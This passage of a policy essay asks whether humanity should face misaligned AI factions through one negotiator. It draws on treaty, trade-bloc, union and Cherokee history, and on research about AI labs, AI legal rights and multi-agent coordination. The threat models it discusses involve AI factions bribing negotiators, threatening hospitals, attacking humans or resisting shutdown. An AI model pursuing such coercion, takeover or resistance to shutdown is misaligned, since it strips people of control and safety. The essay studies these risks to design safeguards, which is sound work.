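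The Constitution banned the states from making treaties at all and made federal treaties binding on state courts. Within a few years, the new government got what the old Congress had failed to get. Britain agreed to leave the forts in a 1794 treaty that Jay negotiated, and Spain opened the Mississippi in 1795. Unity was only part of the reason. Britain had been at war with France since 1793 and did not need another enemy, and Spain was afraid that Britain and the United States would join forces against it. But the new government was also much better able to keep its side of a bargain, and it eventually paid Britain £600,000 to settle the disputed debts. In the earlier arithmetic, the new government had raised *p*, the other side's confidence that it would pay.

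The main check was that two-thirds of the senators present had to approve a treaty. The southern states had a recent reason to want this. In 1786, Jay had asked Congress to let him give up the use of the Mississippi for a generation in return for a trade treaty with Spain, which would mostly have helped northern merchants. Seven northern states voted for the plan and five southern states voted against it, but a treaty needed nine votes, so the plan collapsed. Jay, who warned that foreigners would divide Americans, had himself come close to giving up one region's interests to benefit another. A simple majority would have let him do it, and Sethi and Yoo later found the same danger in their model of ratification.

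The Constitution's opponents, known as Anti-Federalists, thought the Senate was too weak a check on the president's power to make treaties. Thirteen states would have 26 senators. Fourteen made a quorum, and a treaty needed two-thirds of those present, so ten could approve one. Patrick Henry told Virginia's ratifying convention that a president and a few senators could give up navigation rights on the Mississippi, and George Mason objected that they could make law by treaty without the House of Representatives. Alexander Hamilton, who supported the Constitution, agreed that a greedy president might betray the country for money, but he saw that as a reason to make the president share the power with the Senate.

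The Senate kept its check on treaties, but presidents came to need its consent much less often. In its first fifty years, the United States made twice as many treaties as other international agreements, according to *Laws as Treaties?*. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* reports that treaties have made up less than 7% of the total since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest are executive agreements, which bind the United States under international law just as treaties do but do not need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The government now makes hundreds of binding agreements a year but almost no treaties, according to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020). Presidents send a few executive agreements, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, to both houses for a majority vote.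 But in about 93% of cases, neither house votes once the negotiators have finished, according to Hathaway's *The Death of Article II Treaties?*.

Congress still has some control over the agreements presidents make. A study cited by The ALI Adviser found that 88.3% of agreements between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5% on the president's authority alone. Congress had usually given permission in advance, replacing ratification with something closer to a mandate. A mandate is a weaker check if it is broad or decades old, and legislators can't enforce its limits on agreements they haven't seen. Since 1972 the executive branch has had to report its agreements to Congress, but the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found that Congress sometimes learns of them months late, according to the Cato Institute.

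A negotiator for humanity would be under more pressure to do the same, because AI factions can act quickly. Its officers could call an urgent deal a "technical arrangement" and skip ratification. A charter could make this harder by requiring a vote on any deal that transfers more than a set amount of computing power or grants any right to an AI, whatever the officers call it.

### European trade policy

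European countries gave up less than the American states did. In 1957, the members of what became the European Union agreed to bargain over trade as one, but they kept their own armies and most of their foreign policies. Meunier (2000), in *What Single Voice?*, sums up the reasoning with a slogan from France's 1992 referendum on the Maastricht Treaty: "Let's unite. And the world will listen to us."

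Today the European Commission negotiates under a mandate from the Council, where the national governments sit. A committee of national officials follows the talks. The Council normally approves the result by a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the population. Since 2009, most trade agreements have also needed the European Parliament's consent. The Parliament used that power in 2012, when it rejected an international agreement on counterfeit goods by 478 votes to 39, although the Commission had spent years negotiating it.

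In *The EU with a single voice*, Meunier (1997) argued that the voting rules and the Commission's freedom to negotiate affect Europe's terms differently depending on whether the talks are defensive or offensive. If the United States wants Europe to change an existing policy, a unanimity rule makes Europe hard to move, because the most reluctant country can refuse for everyone. This is the advantage of tied hands that Schelling described. If Europe wants the change, the same rule works against it, because the reluctant country can stop the Commission from offering anything in return.

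A negotiator for humanity would need both to refuse dangerous demands, such as a permanent right for an AI to copy itself, and to buy help, perhaps at short notice. Unanimity suits the first task much better than the second. It might therefore make sense to require near-unanimity for irreversible concessions and a smaller majority for ordinary payments in computing power.

European countries have also made side deals. Air travel remained largely outside the common trade policy, and from 1992 the United States offered "open skies" agreements to European countries one by one, beginning with the Netherlands. American airlines gained wide access to European routes, and each country that signed put pressure on its neighbours, whose airports could lose traffic. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that parts of eight countries' agreements with the United States broke EU law. The governments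 then let the Commission negotiate for all of them, and it signed a common agreement in 2007. Getting from the first separate deal to a common one took fifteen years and the help of a court whose rulings the member countries accepted.

### What unity was worth at Turnberry

The EU's largest recent test came in July 2025, when Donald Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed a trade deal at Trump's golf course in Turnberry, Scotland. The United States would charge 15% on most European goods, and Europe would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The 15% rate was lower than the 30% Trump had threatened, but much higher than what European exporters had paid before he returned to office.

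Other countries' terms give a rough idea of how much negotiating together helped the EU. Japan and South Korea, which negotiated alone, also got 15%. Britain, which had left the EU in 2020, had already agreed a basic rate of 10%. So the EU, with about 450 million people, seems to have got no better a headline rate than South Korea, with about 52 million. The EU's size did not guarantee a good deal, but this is weak evidence against unity, because the United States had different complaints about each country and ran no large deficit with Britain in goods. No one can know what Ireland or Slovakia would have got alone.

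One reason may be that Europe was united only on trade. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said at the time that the deal was also about security and Ukraine. European governments depended on American weapons and protection, and unity in the trade talks didn't change that. An AI faction could use the same kind of pressure. If it ran much of the world's software, it could threaten to disrupt hospitals to get better terms on computing power, and a negotiator with authority over computing power alone would have no way to respond.

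The deal also affected Europeans differently. It cut the American tariff on German cars from 27.5% to 15%, and Germany's chancellor welcomed it, while the French prime minister called it a dark day for Europe.

Ratification took almost a year. Trump's threats to take Greenland delayed it, as did a US Supreme Court ruling in February 2026 that struck down many of his tariffs. Trump then threatened "much higher" tariffs unless Europe acted by 4 July, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). The European Parliament approved the main regulation on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, according to its *EU-US trade* (2026). The member states gave final approval nine days later.

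The legislators used the delay to add protections. The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026) reports that the Commission can suspend Europe's concessions if the United States breaks its commitments, and that the concessions expire at the end of 2029 unless Europe renews them. The Commission can also suspend them if American tariffs on European steel stay above 15%, according to *EU Parliament Approves US Trade Deal with Tariff Cuts* (2026). The delay also gave Europeans eleven months to watch how the United States behaved before making their own concessions, although slow ratification is often a weakness.

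They may need those protections soon. On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed new tariffs to replace the ones the court had struck down. Hürriyet Daily News' *Major economies balk at new US tariffs over 'unfair' trade* lists rates of 20% for China and Vietnam, 18% for Indonesia and 17% for India, with the EU, South Korea and Taiwan broadly capped at 15%. The Commission replied that 15% was an "all-inclusive ceiling" that new and existing tariffs together must not exceed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) records that European trade ministers discussed the dispute among themselves and then with the US Trade Representative on 30 November. A day later, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) described steel and aluminium duties of up to 50%.

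The EU's checks on its own negotiator worked reasonably well. Governments and legislators changed the terms on which Europe would deliver its side of the deal, and they can still stop delivery. But these checks did not keep the United States from looking for a new legal basis for its tariffs after it lost the old one. The lesson for a deal with an AI faction is probably to deliver concessions in stages and include the right to stop in the ratified text.

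### American unions

American unions have a stronger monopoly than the Commission, because the law stops individual workers from making their own deals. Before 1935, an employer who faced a union could bargain with somebody else instead. In 1934, a federal labour board examined Houde Engineering, a maker of car parts in Buffalo, which was holding separate talks with the union that most of its workers had voted for and with a rival association. The board decided this defeated the purpose of bargaining, since the company could use one group to weaken the other. Congress adopted the board's solution in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, under which a union chosen by most of the workers in a unit becomes the exclusive representative of them all, including those who voted against it.

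The Supreme Court extended this to individuals. In *J.I. Case v. NLRB* (1944), it held that a company could not use contracts with individual workers to avoid a collective agreement. It was suspicious even of better terms for individuals, because a bonus for one worker may undermine a standard that protects the rest. The rule could be harsh. In 1975 the Court ruled that the law did not protect a group of Black department-store employees in San Francisco who had picketed the store and tried to bargain over racial discrimination without their union, so the store could fire them.

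Workers with a union earn more than similar workers without one, commonly by 10–20% in American studies, but unions may find it easier to organise at companies that already pay well. To account for this, John DiNardo and David Lee compared employers where a union had narrowly won its election with employers where it had narrowly lost. In their 2004 paper, they found that winning had little or no effect on wages. Older and stronger unions may well have achieved more, since unions that barely win may be unusually weak and the elections took place from the 1980s onwards, when American unions were in decline. Sweden also has powerful unions but gives none of them the sole right to negotiate, so the American evidence supports collective bargaining more than it supports exclusivity.

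For nine years, the law gave unions this power without any clear duty to use it fairly. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen represented every fireman on the Louisville & Nashville Railroad under a similar law for railways, but it did not admit Black members. In 1940 it told the railroad and twenty others that it wanted contracts that would eventually remove all Black firemen. The following year it agreed to a rule that limited Black firemen to half the jobs in each class of service. Bester William Steele, a Black fireman, lost a good job on passenger trains to white men with less seniority. He could not negotiate for himself because the Brotherhood had the exclusive right to negotiate for him.

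The Supreme Court ruled for Steele in 1944. It compared the union to a legislature, and held that a body with the power to bargain for everyone must represent them all "without hostile discrimination". This became the duty of fair representation, which now applies to unions generally. The ruling did limit the union's power, but only modestly. The Court did not make the Brotherhood admit Black firemen or give them a vote, and they were still suing it years later. Under a later ruling, workers who sue their union have to show that it acted arbitrarily, discriminated against them or acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove if it merely made a poor bargain.

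Steele's case also shows that ratification may not protect a minority. A vote of the Brotherhood's members would not have helped him, because only the people who gained from the contract could vote. If most governments could ratify an agreement with an AI faction that put all its burdens on a few poor countries, those countries would need a right that the majority could not vote away, and a court willing to enforce it.

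### The company that paid the other side's negotiators

The United Auto Workers (UAW) bargains for workers at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which absorbed Fiat Chrysler in 2021. Prosecutors told Courthouse News that Fiat Chrysler gave senior UAW officials more than $3.5 million in illegal payments between 2009 and 2016, along with parties, meals and luxury goods. It also conspired to pay off a union vice-president's $262,000 mortgage. The company admitted paying the officials to try to win concessions, according to Fox Business' *Automaker FCA US admits paying off union leaders; fined $30M*, and prosecutors said it wanted contracts that would make its labour cost less than its competitors'.

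The $3.5 million in payments was small for what was at stake. If the contracts covered 35,000 workers, it comes to $100 each over eight years, or about $12 a year. No company could have persuaded that many people to accept worse contracts for that amount. Fiat Chrysler did not need the cheaper scheme that Dal Bó describes. Nobody has established how much the company gained from the payments. General Motors sued it, claiming billions of dollars in damage, but the courts dismissed the case.

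Much of the money came through a training centre that the union and the company ran together. Such centres had a sensible purpose, and payments from one would not have looked strange to an auditor. A foundation that held computing power for an AI faction could create a similar opportunity if the negotiator's officers and the faction both had some say in its spending.

Prosecutors convicted more than a dozen people. Alphons Iacobelli, a Fiat Chrysler vice-president, got 66 months in prison for tax evasion and conspiring to pay more than $1.5 million to union officials, according to the Department of Labor. Monica Morgan, whose late husband had run the union's Chrysler department, got 18 months for tax fraud. Two former UAW presidents also went to prison, for embezzling union money. The Justice Department announced that Fiat Chrysler had agreed to a $30 million fine, three years' probation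 and an independent monitor. But nobody was charged until 2017, about eight years after the payments began, and federal investigators, rather than the union's own checks, broke up the scheme.

Convention delegates had always chosen the UAW's president, and one political group had controlled the union's leadership for about seventy years. As part of a settlement with the government, the union accepted a federal monitor and held a referendum, in which members chose direct elections in December 2021 (Labor Notes, *UAW President Shawn Fain Nears Re-election Victory*, 2026). Shawn Fain, an outsider to the old leadership, won the presidency in 2023 and led strikes against all three carmakers that year.

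Fain has since won again. Gruenberg's *UAW's Fain claims re-election with two-thirds of the vote* (2026) reported in October that he had 68% of the vote in unofficial tallies. But few members voted. The World Socialist Web Site's *UAW election debacle* (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, calculates that only 6% of members voted for Fain. If both figures are right, turnout was about 9%. The federal monitor still counts the votes, according to The Straits Times' *UAW rank-and-file vote to pick union leadership* (2026), and in 2025 he accused Fain of retaliating against another senior officer who had resisted some spending requests.

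Direct elections let members remove the group that had run the union during the scandal, which was what supporters of the elections had most wanted, but they did not get most members to pay attention. People with jobs and families might pay as little attention to a negotiator for humanity, so it would be unwise to rely on elections without also having someone work full-time to check the negotiator's books.

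### The Treaty of New Echota

The Cherokees centralised the power to sell land because the United States had repeatedly bought land from individual chiefs. In 1807 a group of Cherokees killed Doublehead, a chief who had taken private rewards for agreeing to sales. The Nation then built a national government with an elected council, and in 1829 the council wrote down an older law that made selling land without the Nation's authority punishable by death. A single negotiator that punishes side deals in this way is the strongest version of the arrangement.

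Giving one body the sole right to negotiate worked for a while for the eastern Cherokees, who gave up no more land between 1819 and 1835. In 1823 William McIntosh, a Creek chief who was helping American commissioners, wrote to a Cherokee leader named John Ross and offered him $2,000 to support a sale. Ross had the letter read aloud in council, and McIntosh fled. Five years later the Cherokees elected Ross principal chief.

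The United States and Georgia then made it hard for the council to function. Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee land and banned the council from meeting there. President Andrew Jackson's administration stopped paying the Nation's annual income to its treasury and offered each Cherokee a tiny share instead. In 1832, the Supreme Court held in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. But Georgia ignored the ruling, and Jackson did not make it comply.

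A minority of Cherokees decided that they would lose their land whatever they did, and would get better terms by selling it while they could. Their leaders included the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot, John Ridge, and John's father, Major Ridge, who had helped to kill Doublehead. They acted out of conviction, not simply for money. They were defeatists in Park and Tegmark's scheme, and events made their pessimism look reasonable.

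In October 1835, the Cherokee council rejected an American offer of $5 million for all the nation's land east of the Mississippi. The American commissioner, John Schermerhorn, called another meeting for December at New Echota, in Georgia, and announced that he would count anyone who stayed away as agreeing. A few hundred of the nation's about 16,000 people came, and some twenty men signed the treaty without the council's authority.

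Ross took a petition with nearly 16,000 names to Washington. The Senate approved the treaty anyway in May 1836, by 31 votes to 15, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. The two-thirds rule had protected southern states from a northern majority, but it didn't protect the Cherokees, who had no senator. In 1838 the army forced them west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died. In 1839, other Cherokees killed both Ridges and Boudinot for signing. The penalty for side deals was death, but it neither prevented the treaty nor reversed it.

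The treaty succeeded because the United States could take what the signers had no right to sell. If it had needed the other 16,000 people to cooperate, a promise from twenty would have been worth very little. A rogue group's promise never to switch an AI off would be worth just as little, but a faction with enough robots or human soldiers to take a data centre by force could use the group's signature as an excuse to do so.

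Even if the United States was strong enough to take the land without a treaty, it had reason to want one. Many Americans opposed removal, and a signed agreement made it easier to get through the Senate and to present as lawful. An AI faction that still depended on some humans might want an agreement for the same reason, to persuade engineers or soldiers that they were carrying out humanity's wishes. The negotiator could prepare for this by making it easy for anyone to check whether an agreement was genuine, for example by publishing every ratified text. Such checks would have done little for the Cherokees, because the senators already knew that Ross objected.

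### What four cases can and cannot show

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. They are well known, and disasters such as New Echota are easier to remember than negotiators who did routine work honestly for decades. Three come from the United States, and the fourth is largely about bargaining with it. A proper study would list all unions, confederations and trade blocs and count how many of their negotiators took bribes or neglected a minority. Nobody seems to have done that with this question in mind.

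Estimates of how much groups gained by uniting are even less reliable, because each group changed in other ways at the same time. The American states, for example, got a treasury and an army along with their single negotiator. There is better evidence on how particular checks on power failed, because court and voting records often show who did what.

None of the four negotiators dealt with anyone who could help its officers take over the world. An AI faction might offer a negotiator's officers control of an army, which is far more than the mortgage payment Fiat Chrysler could offer a union official. The cases therefore provide very little evidence about the risk of an AI-enabled coup, which may be the most important risk.

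They also had outside help that people represented by a single negotiator for humanity would lack. Steele could go to a court that neither the Brotherhood nor the railroad controlled. The UAW's members had federal prosecutors who were independent of the union. Workers who dislike a union can also vote it out or choose another. Britain could leave the EU and make its own trade deals. But outside help was sometimes useless, as the Cherokees found after *Worcester*.

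A body that spoke for everyone could have courts and auditors, but its leaders might be able to appoint their friends as judges and auditors or cut off funding. Rulings by the courts or auditors would have little effect unless governments kept enough power of their own to enforce them.

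## Would people be safer with power left divided?

One way to make sure that governments and courts keep power of their own is never to create a single negotiator. The argument for dividing power is that people can survive a terrible decision if somebody else is still strong enough to correct it. With power divided, nobody has to trust the people in charge or guess whether the danger will come from an ambitious official or from an AI faction that has fooled an honest one.

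### Bengio's network of laboratories

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applied this argument to building AI in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He expects regulation to miss some rogue AIs, because some countries will have weak rules and some companies and armies will cut corners. As a second line of defence, he wants researchers to build safe AIs that are at least as capable as the rogue ones.

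He would spread this work across independent laboratories in several democracies. They would share their discoveries with one another but not with the public, since a rogue AI could read anything they published and plan around it. If one of the democracies collapsed, or one of the labs created a rogue AI by accident, the others would have AIs of similar strength. If a single lab were far ahead, its rogue AI might face no serious opposition.

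The labs would be nonprofits, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. Bengio worries that investors would push a lab to hoard discoveries, and that a government might use its lab against other countries or its own political opponents. He also wants to avoid putting every lab under "a single strong-handed authority", because if that authority failed, all the labs could fail too.

An umbrella organisation would still coordinate the labs, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. That organisation could become the authority Bengio wants to avoid, especially if it decided which labs got computing power. He calls for multilateral checks and balances but leaves their design open.

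Sharing discoveries also makes the labs more likely to fail together. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of producing a rogue AI. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five produce one is only 0.001%. But if there is a 2% chance that they all adopt the same flawed training method, that chance rises to about 2%, and adding more labs hardly reduces it. The labs can't simply stop sharing, because sharing keeps them equally strong.

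Bengio has kept arguing for coalitions. The Logic (2025) reported that he wanted Canada to join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI, so that the United States, China and their technology companies would not dominate it. A month later he was one of the group behind *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, in which Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing power to build competitive models. He has also started a nonprofit lab, LawZero, which has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

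Bengio's emphasis has shifted towards restraint, though. In 2023 he warned that licensing could give dangerous power to the few labs that obtained a licence. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council for licensing and for proof of safety that independent experts would check (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He still named concentrated power as a global threat, alongside misuse and loss of control. Supporting licensing is compatible with opposing concentrated power if labs in many countries can qualify, but a strict enough standard might leave only one or two labs with a licence.

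In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a "plan C" that Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more responsible AI companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin says he has only "medium confidence" in his own views. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he objects that several labs following this plan would end up racing one another, each treating the others as a threat to the public. He would rather spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organisation had a decisive advantage.

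### Many small contracts instead of one grand bargain

Bengio's labs would defend people against rogue AIs without making deals with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) think ordinary people and companies could make such deals themselves. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposes letting AIs sign contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can.

The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace.

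A peace agreement between humans and the AI would not solve the problem. If the AI broke the agreement and won, there would be no court left to enforce it, and perhaps no humans left to sue. The largest promises that a single negotiator could obtain would have the same weakness.

Smaller promises are enforceable. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could award damages if either side failed to deliver. In the model, each such trade gives each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Neither side has to promise peace, because either would lose its future trade by starting a war.

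Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say in a footnote that it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. It can do more damage than that. If each trade is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the one before it, the whole future of trading is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, and it exceeds 5,000 only if

$$\delta > 0.9994.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.999, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so the AI would attack. How patient an AI must be to prefer peace depends on how often it trades. An AI making a thousand trades a day could value tomorrow at not much more than half of today and still prefer peace. One that traded once a month would have to discount the future by less than 1% a year. An AI that expects a more capable successor to replace it soon, like the earlier model in Redwood Research's story, might not be that patient.

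Even when trade is worth more than war, the model has a second stable outcome in which both sides attack. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by offering to trade. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

Small contracts would also let people undercut one another. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the two sides share the gain from a trade equally, and each goes from 1 to 3. If many companies competed to supply the same computing power, the AI could take almost the whole gain, getting close to 5 per trade and leaving the company with little more than 1. That would give the AI a stronger reason to keep the peace. A single negotiator would get humans a better price, but might give the AI less reason to keep the peace.

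Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives fail if an AI could win a war with almost no losses, or if humans have nothing left that it wants. They think both situations are further away than they seem. Even an AI that is better than humans at every task may gain by leaving its less valuable work to them, as a busy surgeon gains by hiring someone to do the filing. They also warn that an AI allowed to copy itself without oversight could destabilise the arrangement, because the copies could coordinate with one another. A faction made up of copies would be able to do this from the start.

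Trade could also make an AI rich enough to win a war later. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to its rights. It could not buy weapons or improve itself without oversight, and it would have to log how it used its computing power. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules because it would own property.

Bengio told the Guardian that giving AIs rights "would be a huge mistake" because people would no longer be allowed to shut them down, according to *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*. The objection has force against Salib and Goldstein's plan, even though a right to life for AIs is not their main proposal. They would let an AI sue anyone who intentionally destroyed it, and they concede that society might find it hard to withdraw rights once AIs were part of everyday life. They expect people to unite against AIs after a frightening enough attack, but by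 then it could be too late.

Small contracts also cannot secure a promise that needs everyone's consent, such as never switching an AI off. And they can harm people who never signed them, for instance if a technician sells a rival faction's secrets.

### One AI project or several?

The narrower question of whether to merge the West's AI companies into one project involves many of the same tradeoffs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Hadshar and Davidson, compares a single project with several on racing, security and concentrated power. By "western" they mostly mean American.

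Racing each other may tempt American companies to neglect safety, and a merger would end that race. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that regulation could also slow it, and that rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its computing power, and could use that lead to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond with a merger of its own, and it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China.

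It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and try harder.

The effect on power is clearer. If there is only one project, no competitor has both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, and nobody outside has comparable AI. A president can also work more closely with one project than with five. These conditions make a coup easier, for reasons Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar later set out in their report on coups. A charter could require the project to sell access to its models and accept outside inspection, but the project's leaders could drop such a policy whenever they liked, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

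Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably be bad overall, because of the risk from concentrated power. They are much surer that nobody should be confident either way. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field put it, and say a higher estimate might change their answer.

Readers of the note raised two objections that matter even more if several AI factions exist. One is that a thief needs to break into only the least secure project. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model when there is one project, but a 33% chance of stealing from each of three separate projects, the chance of at least one theft rises to 70%. Hadshar and Davidson's point about motivation doesn't answer this objection, because the example already assumes that each separate project is harder to steal from.

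The other objection is that every project adds a separate chance of creating a misaligned AI. If five projects each have a 10% chance of creating a rogue AI, the chance of at least one is 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. Five projects could still be safer if the others can contain the rogue, but in this example they would have to succeed about three times in four to match the risk of a single project.

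People disagree about whether that is realistic. The reader who made this objection thinks destruction is easier than defence, since people die easily and an attacker can threaten their families. A defender of having several projects replied that one project's success could help the rest. If two labs out of five learned how to align AI, they could share the method or use their AIs to test the others, whereas a single project with the same odds would have a 60% chance of failing, and then nobody would know how. The same person later judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six. That seems sensible, because the second project provides most of the protection against a monopoly and each further one adds another risk.

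Hadshar and Davidson suggest some arrangements between these extremes. Several companies could go on developing AI but need a central body's approval to train any much more capable system. Or regulators could make the leading company sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one, which would limit its lead.

### What people lose by acting separately

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubts that giving everyone their own AI agent would be enough to let people stay independent and stand up to powerful institutions. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that humans will slowly lose influence as AIs take over their roles in the economy and government, without any sudden seizure of power.

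A person suing a large company today may face better lawyers, but human ability limits how much better those lawyers can be. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for a much stronger model and run it for longer. Kulveit adds that a company can design its AIs to share information and work together, while the agents of thousands of individuals have different goals and may struggle to coordinate. He thinks personal agents would help a little, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

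This argument comes from a short essay and has no experiment to support it. Kulveit's group wanted to study how AIs of unequal ability bargain, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of funding. The concern still seems serious for small contracts. A court can make an AI deliver what it promised, but it will usually enforce a bad price too. A person negotiating with an AI faction through a cheap agent might sign thousands of enforceable contracts that were all slightly unfair.

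There is better evidence on coordination. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran AI agents through 77 simulated scenarios in which several people had to share something scarce. They compared having one agent, the coordinator, serve everyone with giving each person a separate agent, which could message the other agents in some runs but not in others. They used up to five models and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

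In the hardest setting, four to sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers competed to get their fixes into a software release, and in a third, urgent patients tried to get appointments at a fully booked clinic. Claude Opus 5 did worse with separate agents in all three, even when the agents could talk to each other. The scores for the first two are shares of the best achievable result. The clinic's score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

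| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Some of the failures were like those of human committees. When the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the meal and trip tasks, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't received it before ordering. Messaging didn't reliably help. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better when they could not message one another.

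Paliskara and colleagues also found ways for separate agents to catch up. In the software release, Opus 5 agents that all had the same order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one, and better than the coordinator. In the clinic, a common set of instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%. For the meals and trips, they reran cases in which Opus 5 had failed. With no changes, 45% of the reruns succeeded. Giving one agent the sole right to place the order raised this only to 47%, while blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages raised it to 73%.

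That comparison offers some evidence about a single negotiator. An exclusive right to sign did little good by itself, but requiring the signer to listen first helped a lot. The fixes that worked are closer to a coordinated mandate and the rule that nobody answers alone than to an exclusive negotiator. In the computing budget, however, teams with a leader always did better than teams without one, and in groups of four and eight they could beat the coordinator if the leader was told to rank jobs by value.

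We can learn much less from the experiments about whether humanity should bargain as one. The coordinator wanted nothing for itself, and no AI faction tried to bribe or mislead it. Paliskara and colleagues therefore measured the losses from acting separately, but not the risks of putting someone in charge. Their agents were also sharing a resource among themselves, with no opponent to play them off against one another. Such an opponent would probably hurt separate agents if it needed only one of them to cooperate, and might do more damage under a coordinator it could corrupt. The results are good evidence that sensible agents with separate clients can do badly as a group, but weak evidence about how much governments would lose in this way.

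### Divided power that can still coordinate

Separate agents can coordinate with little help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of past results and had eight jobs to complete. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but it fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Gemini's groups also did best with different numbers, though Haiku's agents made the same choice whatever number they received. The numbers weren't instructions, but they probably helped by giving otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently. Someone still had to assign them.

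In dealing with AI factions, the important difference between coordinated and merely fragmented power is how many people they have to win over. Suppose five governments each hold a copy of a dangerous model that a faction wants, and the faction has a 10% chance of corrupting any one of them. It has a 41% chance of getting the model. If a single negotiator holds the only copy and is just as corruptible, the chance is 10%. If at least three of the five governments must agree to release the model, the chance falls to about 0.9%.

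Requiring three of five governments to agree needn't make humans too slow to act. If each government is unavailable or unreasonable 20% of the time, at least three can still agree 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single negotiator and 33% if all five must agree. These figures assume that the governments fail independently. The odds would be much worse if all five relied on the same AI adviser, or if the faction used the bribes Dal Bó described, which work against any majority short of unanimity.

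Buterin has suggested a physical version of this safeguard, splitting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) between jurisdictions so that no single organisation controls all of them. Unlike a promise to consult the others, this would restrain a government that had already decided to cheat. But it would not help if the faction had already copied the model elsewhere.

Those who hold power must also stay roughly equal. If one company's AI became far stronger than the rest, the others could neither check its claims nor resist it, even if their agreement still gave them a veto. Regulators could prevent that by forcing the leader to sell models to its rivals, but only if they could make it comply. They would have to start while the leader still needed customers, chips or permission from someone else.

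## How does the risk of a lasting human tyranny compare with the risk of AI takeover?

Dividing power mainly protects people from one another. If a single negotiator would better protect them from AI factions, people have to decide how much extra risk of lasting tyranny to accept in exchange. In a lasting tyranny, one person or a small group rules nearly everyone for decades or longer, and nobody can remove them.

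### A break-even rule

Let *a* now stand for the fall in the chance of AI takeover that a single negotiator brings, and *t* for the rise in the chance of lasting tyranny. Let *r* be how bad the tyranny would be relative to takeover, so that an *r* of 0.5 makes it half as bad. The negotiator is worth having if

$$a > rt.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a single negotiator would cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of tyranny from 5% to 12%. Then *a* is 5 percentage points and *t* is 7, and the benefit and harm balance when *r*, the badness of tyranny relative to takeover, is 5/7, or about 0.71. Someone should therefore want the negotiator if they think tyranny is half as bad as takeover, but not if they think the two are equally bad.

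The rule leaves out smaller effects, such as the better terms a negotiator might win and the lesser abuses its officers might commit. Under the rule, *r* matters only if the negotiator lowers one risk and raises the other. However bad tyranny is, a negotiator is worth having if it lowers both risks and not if it raises both.

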